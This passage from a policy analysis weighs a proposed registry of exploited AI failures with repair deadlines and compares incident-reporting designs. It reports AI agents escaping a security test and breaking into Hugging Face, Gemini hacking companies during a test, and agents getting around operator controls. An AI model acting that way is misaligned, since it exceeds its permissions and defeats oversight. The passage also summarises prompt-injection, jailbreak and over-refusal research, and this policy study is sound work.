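The closest proposal is a July 2026 Senate bill from Warner (2026), the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. Under the bill, NIST would keep a public database of AI security and safety incidents, including accidents. Reporting would be voluntary, and the section on the database sets no deadlines for repairs. NIST would give priority to incidents that involve critical infrastructure, that could severely affect the people or economy of the United States, or that involve AI systems widely used there, which would include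 popular chatbots. Other proposals have a narrower purpose. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers report incidents to a government agency within 24 hours, and that the agency contain them and strengthen defences against threats to national security. A registry with that purpose would probably tilt towards the government's own risks, as the KEV catalog does.

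### Failures that nobody has exploited yet

A registry of exploited failures would leave out dangers that researchers have demonstrated but attackers have not used. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that in June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The registry would not list this danger until someone used such a worm in an attack. By then a repair might come too late, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

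The registry would also leave out failures that involve no attacker. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had exploited the agents, so the registry would not list the break-in. If the staff who prevent such escapes had to spend their time meeting registry deadlines, the next escape could be worse.

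The best reply to the concern about distortion is that people are bad at guessing which flaws attackers will use, which is the reasoning behind CISA's catalog. A recorded attack on one model is also a useful warning to other developers, because many attacks work on nearly all models. The worst unexploited failures already get some separate attention through state laws on catastrophic risk and bounties for jailbreaks related to biological weapons.

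This reply is convincing for common attacks such as fraud, where lessons from the first hundred victims can help protect the next hundred thousand people. It is much less convincing for a failure that could kill thousands of people the first time it is exploited.

### Slow and private harms

A registry limited to exploited failures would exclude harms that have no attacker, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Suppose a lonely person starts talking to a chatbot every evening and, over a year, stops seeing friends. This harm has no clear date, and the only record may be a long series of ordinary conversations. Even Warner's bill, which covers accidents, defines an incident as an "event", which poorly fits dependence that builds up gradually.

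A theft is much easier to list than dependence. It has a date, a victim and a sum of money, and an official can check whether the same attack still works. Multitask theory predicts that a developer with a deadline to fix the flaw that allowed the theft will put less effort into reducing dependence, because progress on dependence is hard to measure.

Defenders of a registry can answer that developers would still have the existing reasons to deal with dependence, such as lawsuits and bad press. Developers would neglect dependence more than they do now only if addressing it required the same people or equipment as fixing exploited flaws. The security staff who trace attacks probably don't also study long conversations. But both kinds of repair may require retraining the same model, and then they could compete for computing time, testing and a place in the next release. Developers don't publish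 enough about how they organise this work to show how often that happens.

Other records could cover some of what a registry misses. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends that governments support independent incident databases, which could provide a check on companies' reports and fill gaps in neglected sectors. These databases would help less with emotional dependence, which they also tend to miss.

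### Blocking the example or removing its cause

To meet a deadline, a developer would have to show that the listed attack no longer works. The easiest way might be to block that attack without fixing its cause, as Langflow's developers did when they put a login in front of unsafe code. A model's developer could likewise train it to refuse the exact request in the registry. Whether this protects anyone depends on how well safety training generalises to attacks it did not include.

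In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to repair ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks and prompt injection, in small models. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again. In the main experiment, the score combined three to five tests of the same failure, and a method scored zero if any test showed no improvement. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a further test that the agents had never seen.

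The results were very different when the agents worked with a single test. For prompt injection, the best method closed 71% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score on that test. On two other prompt injection tests, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. The researchers then repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, giving each of three teams of agents a different test. Each team's best method improved the model's score on the team's own test but made almost no difference, on average, on the tests the team had not seen.

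A registry entry that describes one attack is much like a single test, and it could also reward a model for refusing too much. Chen and colleagues rejected some methods because they made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one jailbreak test, those methods closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for the methods they accepted. A developer in a hurry could meet its deadline with a model that no longer answers reasonable questions about medicines, and the registry would not record the people the model turned away.

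Other studies are more encouraging:

- *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that stopped 96.4% of attacks on average after training on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks among them. Training on a mixture that included two kinds of jailbreak raised this only to 96.6%.
- *ARMOR* (2025) trained a model to work out the real intention behind a request. The researchers left three kinds of attack out of the training, and the model still resisted them better than two rival methods did.
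- *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) used cases where a model refused a plain request but accepted a disguised version of it. The training aims to make the model treat both in the same way.
- *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) trained a model on its own recorded failures as an agent. It became better at judging whether unfamiliar agents had behaved safely, although judging safety is not the same as behaving safely.

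The least encouraging result comes from *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026), which adapted models to handle requests in an altered form. The models were almost as capable with altered requests as with ordinary ones, but their safety training carried over badly. One model failed on 14% of harmful requests in the ordinary form and 66% in the altered form.

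These studies suggest that training generalises better when it targets the harmful purpose of a request, or covers many different examples, than when it targets one test. Most of them used small models and fixed collections of attacks. Real attackers change their methods when a defence works, so results in practice could be worse.

However, a registry could also make broad repairs easier. Chen and colleagues point out that automated researchers have nothing to work on when a failure is unknown or too rare to test. A well-documented attack would give them a starting point. Such work is also becoming cheap. An AI agent in the study cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a safety audit covering all ten failures, close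 to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released.

A broad repair might therefore fit within a 14-day deadline, though people would still need time to check and release it. But developers would have little reason to attempt one if they could meet the registry's requirements by blocking only the listed attack.

### Looking less and classifying narrowly

A registry could discourage developers from looking for exploited failures if each one they find brings a deadline and bad publicity. They could monitor their systems less closely or delay reporting until they are certain. This is a bigger problem for AI models than for software that customers run themselves, because the developer often holds the only records of what its model did.

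Some developers have been slow to disclose failures even without a registry. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google told the public almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare statistics website, then emailed a general public inbox.

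Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a frank report may set out what failed and what the engineers knew at the time. These details help other developers prevent a repeat, but they also help anyone who wants to sue or prosecute the company.

A company could also avoid a listing through the way it classifies an incident. In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and gets around its operator's controls. The definition excludes actions that an attacker directed, for example through prompt injection. The distinction makes sense, but if only attacks carried a deadline, a company that was unsure why its agent had misbehaved would have a reason to call the event a control incident. Hidden instructions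 could be anywhere in the material the agent had read, so an outsider would struggle to prove the company wrong.

Existing definitions already exclude important cases or leave their status unclear. California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the think tank GovAI. OpenAI did report the break-in to the EU's AI Office, though Fischer and Presta say it is unclear whether the law required this. Even a clear duty to report may not ensure compliance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions evidence that few people comply with some mandatory reporting rules in other fields, such as rules for reporting bad reactions to vaccines.

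Publicity can also make companies look harder for failures, which is a good reply to this worry. After the Hugging Face break-in, AI developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed, according to Matias and Zhang. A registry could have the same effect if an entry about one company's model led others to check their own.

Outsiders can also catch what a company misses. CISA gets most of its evidence of exploitation from outsiders, and victims of attacks on AI models could report them too. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. But the agreement is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

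The US government has not settled how much pressure to apply. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that AI companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models, but its statement named no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). By late November the task force was urging agencies to give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they voluntarily reported security flaws and incidents in good faith (Newsroom America, 2026, *Media Monitor*). This suggests that officials also think fear of punishment discourages reporting.

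The evidence supports this worry better than the other three, because self-driving companies, including Cruise, left important events and details out of their reports. Outsiders would find an AI developer's reports even harder to check.

### Harms that a registry could bring forward

Developers do not rank failures by symmetric user risk today, so the fair comparison is between a registry and the pressures they already face.

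Publicity is one of the pressures that shape what developers fix, as OpenAI's quick withdrawal of a version of ChatGPT that flattered users suggests. Fraud victims are often scattered and embarrassed, so they may never attract that kind of attention. A registry could still list the fraud if a bank or the police reported it.

Legal risk also puts uneven pressure on developers. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits, rather than new rules, to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt US law covers AI agents that act on their own. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission, and it may be impossible to identify such a person when an AI agent acts by itself. When a criminal exploits a model, the culprit is clear, but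 the developer isn't necessarily liable. A registry deadline would give the developer a reason to act whether or not a victim could win in court.

Developers may also favour paying customers, since losing a large contract costs far more than annoying a free user. But no published study seems to have measured whether developers fix failures sooner for paying customers. Bug bounty rules offer only a hint that they do, by rewarding attacks that matter a great deal to companies that buy AI products.

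A registry could therefore help people whose losses cost the developer little, as long as someone harmed them by exploiting a failure. This group could be large, since many incidents in the AI Incident Database stem from deliberate misuse, but a strict registry would leave out incidents in which the tools worked as intended.

### Two failures and one deadline

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant to a government benefits agency and also runs a free chatbot. Attackers hide instructions in documents they send to the agency, and the assistant leaks people's records. The chatbot gives wrong information about the cost of loans, without any attacker. The registry lists only the leak. Using invented numbers, suppose that fixing the leak would save 6,000 people an average of $500 each, or $3 million in total, while fixing the chatbot would save 200,000 users an average of $50 each, or $10 million.

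Each fix would take one team a month, as would a new feature that would earn the company $4 million but protect nobody. The company values fixing the leak at $2 million because it wants to keep the agency as a customer. It values the loan fix at $8 million if it cares a lot about consumers and $3 million if it cares little. Each team takes the most valuable project still available.

If the company would have to pay a penalty for missing the deadline on the leak, fixing the leak becomes more valuable by that amount. With a $3 million penalty, it is worth $5 million to the company, and with a $10 million penalty it is worth $12 million. The table shows how much harm the company prevents that month:

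| Teams | Concern for consumers | No registry | $3 million penalty | $10 million penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Strong | $10 million | $10 million | $3 million |
| One | Weak | $0 | $3 million | $3 million |
| Two | Strong | $10 million | $13 million | $13 million |
| Two | Weak | $10 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Three | Either | $13 million | $13 million | $13 million |

With one team and strong concern, the company would fix the loan advice without a penalty. The smaller penalty doesn't change that choice, but the larger one makes the company fix the leak instead, and users lose $7 million of protection. With one team and weak concern, the company would build the feature without a penalty, so either penalty helps.

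If the company has two teams and its concern for consumers is strong, the deadline makes it drop the feature and fix both failures. If its concern is weak, it would build the feature and fix the loan advice without the deadline. The deadline makes it drop the loan fix, its least valuable project, and users are $7 million worse off. A registry can therefore do harm even at a company that cares little about consumers. With three teams, the company completes all three projects with or without the deadline.

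The registry helps when the developer makes the listed fix instead of building the feature, and does harm when the developer makes it instead of the loan fix. In this example, the larger penalty has no advantage over the smaller one, because it gets the leak fixed in only one more case, and users are worse off in that case.

The registry produces a much better result if it can also list the consumer failure. Suppose criminals are exploiting the chatbot to steer people towards fraudulent loans, fixing its loan advice would stop them, and each missed deadline costs the company $3 million. For a company with one team and weak concern, the loan fix is now worth $6 million, compared with $5 million for the leak and $4 million for the feature. The company fixes the loan advice and prevents $10 million of harm, whereas without a registry it would have prevented none.

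### What would change the answer

The most useful evidence would be records of what developers postpone to meet a deadline. FedRAMP's new rules take effect on 7 December 2026, so researchers could soon ask AI companies which projects they delayed to fix a listed flaw. A registry would look much better if the companies mostly delayed new features, but the worry about displacement would be justified if they delayed safety work for consumers.

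Evidence about the quality of repairs could also change the answer. Independent testers could wait a few months after a developer fixed a publicly known attack, then try variants the developer had not seen. If most variants failed, narrow repair would be a smaller problem than the single-test experiments suggest.

Researchers could check whether companies are doing less to look for failures by tracking who discovers each one first. New York's reporting law takes effect in January 2027, and fines under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act begin that December. If outsiders found a larger share of failures after these dates, companies might have cut back their monitoring, or outsiders might have become better at finding failures. To tell which, researchers would need to know how much monitoring the companies did before and after.

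The case for a registry depends partly on the belief that developers currently neglect some users. A study could compare how long equally harmful failures remain unfixed in free and paid products. If free users waited no longer than paying ones, there would be less neglect for a registry to correct. A registry's usefulness would also depend on how often an attack on one model later harms users of another. If this were rare, a list of past attacks would be a poor guide to what other developers should fix next.

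## How could a registry be designed to reduce distortion?

A registry of exploited AI failures would do the most damage if it rewarded narrow repairs, set the same deadline however serious the harm, and listed only attacks that one government cared about. Existing lists and reporting systems suggest ways to avoid each of these faults, though all of these methods have drawbacks.

### Listing a class of failure

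A KEV entry names one flaw, so agencies could meet their deadline with a Langflow repair that blocked only one route of attack. An AI registry could instead name a class of failure, such as "hidden instructions in web pages make the assistant give users false phone numbers". The AI Incident Database has a related concept, the "variant", which McGregor and colleagues define as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known one. If another web page tricked the same chatbot in the same way, that would be a variant of the existing entry.

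The developer would have to pass a test on attacks it had not seen in order to close an entry. An independent tester could publish a few examples of the listed type of attack, keep the rest secret, and try the secret ones on the repaired model. If 100 secret attacks all fail, the tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of similar attacks would succeed. The tester should also send harmless requests, because a model could pass by refusing everything.

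These tests would be expensive to maintain because a developer can train the model on the attacks that got through, so each new attempt to pass needs a fresh batch. Deciding how wide a class should be is also hard. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, ask whether any set of categories can cover all incidents without becoming too coarse to be informative. An entry for all prompt injection might never close, while an entry for a single web page would again encourage a narrow repair.

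### Matching the deadline to the harm

BOD 26-04 varies its deadlines with a machine's exposure, and the EU AI Act varies its reporting deadlines with the type of harm. Neither takes account of how many people a failure affects. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, lists the information a registry would need to do so, including how severe the harm was, how many people it reached, how long it lasted, whether it can be undone and whether it fell disproportionately on one group. Dixon and Frase leave the method for combining these factors into a score to later work.

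A registry could score every failure by the same simple measure, users' expected weekly loss. If 400,000 people each have a 0.5% chance of losing $200 in a week, the expected loss is $400,000, which might justify a 3-day deadline. A failure with an expected loss of $4,000 a week could wait for the next planned release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests scaling the paperwork for incident reports to severity too, which would leave developers more time for repairs.

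A registry could also let a developer postpone a listed repair while it works on a more harmful failure. In the benefits agency example, permission to postpone repairing the leak would have let the company with one team fix its loan advice first, despite the $10 million penalty.

No existing list seems to have such a rule, and developers could abuse it because they hold most of the data on how many people a failure affects. A regulator could require a written estimate, compare it later with complaints from users, and impose the original penalty if the company had exaggerated. That would take skilled staff, who would have to decide quickly if the deadline was only 3 days away.

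### Confidential reports of near misses

A registry could accept confidential reports of near misses alongside its public list. Suppose an attacker's hidden instructions make an AI assistant try to send a user's savings to a criminal, but the bank blocks the payment. The user loses no money, but other developers could learn from the event. Confidential reporting would also give developers less reason to avoid looking for failures.

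The best-known system of this kind is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and other aviation workers can report anything they believe made flying less safe, including their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for the system, but the space agency NASA runs it. The FAA recognised that its power to punish people would discourage them from trusting the system, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by the pilots' association AOPA.

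To protect the people who file reports, NASA removes identifying details before publishing their accounts. Under FAA guidance, the FAA will not ask for the reports and NASA will not hand them over. A federal regulation also bars the FAA from using them to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

The FAA may still learn of a pilot's mistake in another way. If the pilot filed a report within 10 days, the FAA can find that the pilot broke a rule but waive the penalty, such as a licence suspension. The finding stays on the pilot's record, as Midwest Flyer explains. The waiver is available only if the mistake was inadvertent and the pilot has not been found guilty of another violation in the previous five years. Reports of accidents and crimes get no protection, and NASA forwards them to the authorities with names included.

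Aviation workers trust the system. It receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *CALLBACK*, the system's newsletter. Its director told NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, that the system had never broken a reporter's confidentiality. The director also credited the reports with producing the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical stages of a flight.

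It is harder to tell how many accidents the system has prevented. NASA has sent out more than 8,150 safety alerts, but that figure measures its activity rather than the results. The number of reports doesn't measure safety either, because it depends on people's willingness to report. When reports to a different voluntary aviation programme fell in 2025, the Air Charter Safety Foundation cautioned that employees might just be taking part less, according to the aviation news service AIN (2025).

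The model has also failed elsewhere. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes a similar system for US railways, also run by NASA, which only 23 of 800 companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because they compete intensely and guard their technical details. Removing names might not help much, because so few companies run the largest chatbots that readers could often guess which one a report described.

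A confidential reporting system for AI would need limits like those of the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Otherwise, a developer could keep an exploited failure off the public list by reporting it confidentially.

### Where researchers' proposals conflict

Researchers disagree about whether reporting near misses should be compulsory. Dixon and Frase would require it, because near misses resemble harmful incidents in everything but the outcome and can reveal what prevented the harm. They would keep reporting voluntary for hazards, which are unsafe conditions that have not yet led to any event. Wei and Heim studied nine industries and found that near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary. They accept that it could be compulsory, but note a consensus that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses.

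The proposals also differ in their aims. Wei and Heim distinguish learning from past incidents from holding companies responsible for them. They find that one system rarely does both well, because fear of fines discourages frank reports, so they suggest governments may need separate systems. Dixon and Frase want compulsory, voluntary and public reports to contain the same basic information, and they want an independent agency to investigate the most significant incidents. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would use incident reports to make developers improve their security and safety procedures, which is closer to enforcement than to the ASRS.

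Many proposals for AI incident reporting are too vague to compare. Of 30 articles that Wei and Heim examined, 18 did not specify whether reporting would be compulsory and 21 did not discuss anonymity. Only three covered all seven design questions in Wei and Heim's framework.

Some evidence suggests that compulsory reporting can reduce harm. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% when companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. But some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. An AI registry that exempted "control incidents" could create a similar loophole.

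### Letting several observers make claims

Under any of these designs, a single government could still decide whose harm to list. The Global CVE initiative (GCVE), run by Luxembourg's CIRCL, lets many organisations publish their own claims that attackers are using a flaw. Dulaunoy (2026), in *GCVE*, argues that this suits the evidence because a government, a software company and a research team may each see different attacks. The model has been in use since February 2026, when GCVE (2026) announced software that lets any organisation run its own catalog.

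Each claim identifies the flaw and can give the source of the evidence, the date of the first known attack and the date of the claim. It can also include the type of evidence, a rating from 0 to 1 of confidence in that evidence, and the victims' countries. Organisations don't have to publish sensitive evidence. GCVE digitally signs its directory of participating organisations so that readers can detect tampering, but Dulaunoy does not describe signatures on individual claims.

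A draft of the format by GCVE (2026) uses one of the PHP2Shell flaws as an example. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation, had recorded 870 connections to its honeypots on 22 October, four days before CISA listed the flaw. The draft rates confidence in this evidence at 0.6 and notes that the connections do not show that attackers broke into a real victim's system. An administrator who trusted Shadowserver could have acted on this evidence without waiting for CISA.

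A similar AI registry could record harms to people whom the US government does not represent. If criminals exploited a chatbot's answers in Swahili, a Kenyan consumer group could publish the evidence without having to show that the attack mattered to a federal agency. GCVE's records can already describe online services as well as versioned software, which would suit AI models. The format would still need to cover failures that don't count as vulnerabilities.

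Even if a registry lets anyone publish, some groups may not be able to afford to. In September 2026, the directory of catalogs that GCVE (2026) announced had five sources, including three public bodies, all American or European. GCVE's *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs* page shows 1,730 entries from CISA and 28 from CIRCL. Groups in poorer countries would probably need money and technical help to investigate attacks.

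When observers disagree, GCVE keeps all their claims. An observer can mark an attack as confirmed, suspected or disputed, and readers decide whom to trust. An organisation that no longer stands by its claim should mark it as withdrawn instead of deleting it, so that anyone who copied the claim can see the change.

This works for an administrator choosing what to patch, but a regulator enforcing a legal deadline needs a single answer. The regulator might start the countdown once two observers have confirmed an attack. Suppose each observer has a 10% chance of wrongly confirming an attack that never happened. If they investigate separately, the chance that both are wrong is 1%, but if one copies the other, it is still 10%. The regulator would therefore have to check that the observers' evidence was independent.

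A company could also publish false claims about a competitor. Dulaunoy accepts that some records may be misleading or malicious, and relies on readers to block sources they distrust. This protection is too weak when a claim can lead to a penalty. A regulator could publish every claim but set deadlines only for those from observers it had vetted. But if it vetted mostly American companies, the old bias would return. Dulaunoy leaves studies of speed, coverage and false alarms to future work, so it is too early to tell whether several observers do better than one official list.

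### Would public detail help attackers?

Criminals could use a public registry to learn how to attack AI models. The danger is greater than with the KEV catalog, whose entries all have a remedy, because an attack on one model may also work on others that nobody has repaired. Wei and Heim accept that publishing security flaws carries risks, but they consider sharing information about safety hazards essential for learning.

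As a compromise, a registry could publish the class of failure, the harm, the dates and the test results, but give the exact attack only to developers and approved testers. The FAS, a US science policy organisation, has proposed a similar division for a federal reporting hub, probably at NIST, where only government agencies could see sensitive details of AI systems.

Secrecy would make the registry less useful, because independent researchers could not check repairs, and a small company might not learn that its own chatbot had the same weakness. The registry could release the details after a fixed period, such as 90 days, unless the attack still worked on other widely used models. Some failures, such as a method of getting a model to help with biological weapons, should probably stay off the public list altogether.

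### How a regulator could measure displacement

Even a well-designed registry might delay more valuable repairs, so a regulator should also track unlisted failures. The regulator would need to choose its tracking method before the first listing because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, there is no agreed way to compare AI incident data over time.

The regulator could begin by collecting a sample of unlisted failures from complaints, independent tests and incident databases. Complaints matter because automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents. The sample should include failures that affect free and paying users, and failures in languages other than English.

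Testers would then report each failure to the developer through the usual channels and check weekly whether it still occurred. The developer should not know which reports belong to the sample, or it could fix those first. The regulator would compare repair rates before and after each listing, and use developers that had no new listing to estimate how the rates would have changed without one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has 200 unlisted failures in the sample, half of them in English. The registry then lists a different failure with a short deadline. Over the same weeks, the repair rate at other developers falls by 1 percentage point, perhaps because of a holiday:

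| Language of failure | Repaired per week before listing | Expected without listing | Actual rate after listing | Slowdown due to listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12% | 11% | 11% | None |
| Other languages | 8% | 7% | 4% | 3 points |
| All | 10% | 9% | 7.5% | 1.5 points |

People who use other languages bear the whole delay, which the average does not show. After four weeks, about 85 of the 100 failures in those languages remain, compared with 75 without the listing. Adding up the extra failures still open at the end of each week gives about 27 additional weeks of exposure. If each failure costs users $5,000 a week, the delay costs them about $135,000.

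Suppose the deadline also brought the listed repair forward by two weeks and saved users $100,000 a week, or $200,000 in total. The listing would then have done more good than harm within the sample. But if the sample contained only a tenth of the developer's unlisted failures and the rest followed the same pattern, the delay would cost $1.35 million in total, far more than the benefit.

With only one listing, a difference of ten repairs could partly be chance, so the regulator would need to combine results from many listings. It would also have to separate the deadline's effect from the attack's, since a serious attack takes up engineers' time even without a registry. Records of how developers handled similar attacks before the registry opened would help.

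Testers should keep checking failures after developers fix them. If a developer fixes 50 failures by the deadline and 20 return within three months, looking only at repair times would make its record seem much better than it is. Sidhu and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed whether a repeated failure counts as one incident or several. A registry could keep one entry for each class of failure and add the date of each recurrence, so that users could count either way.

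### A list with no deadlines

The simplest way to prevent deadlines from distorting priorities is not to set any. The ASRS, for example, has none. According to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, NASA passes safety information to the authorities, who decide whether to act. A registry without deadlines could still warn other developers and inform customers, while leaving each company free to fix the most harmful failure first. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for paying teachers a fixed salary when the school can measure only part of their work.

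The drawback is that some developers would ignore the list. A company that cares little about some of its users may not fix the failures that harm them. The KEV catalog also seems to have a stronger effect on federal agencies, which have to meet its deadlines, than on organisations that don't.

A government could start by listing failures without deadlines and measuring how long each class remained unfixed. It could then add deadlines only for harmful classes that developers were neglecting. For less dangerous failures, it could choose at random which ones received a deadline first. It could then compare how many unlisted failures developers repaired in the weeks after listings with and without deadlines. If they repaired fewer after listings with deadlines, that would be much stronger evidence than a simple comparison of companies that deadlines draw work away from other repairs.
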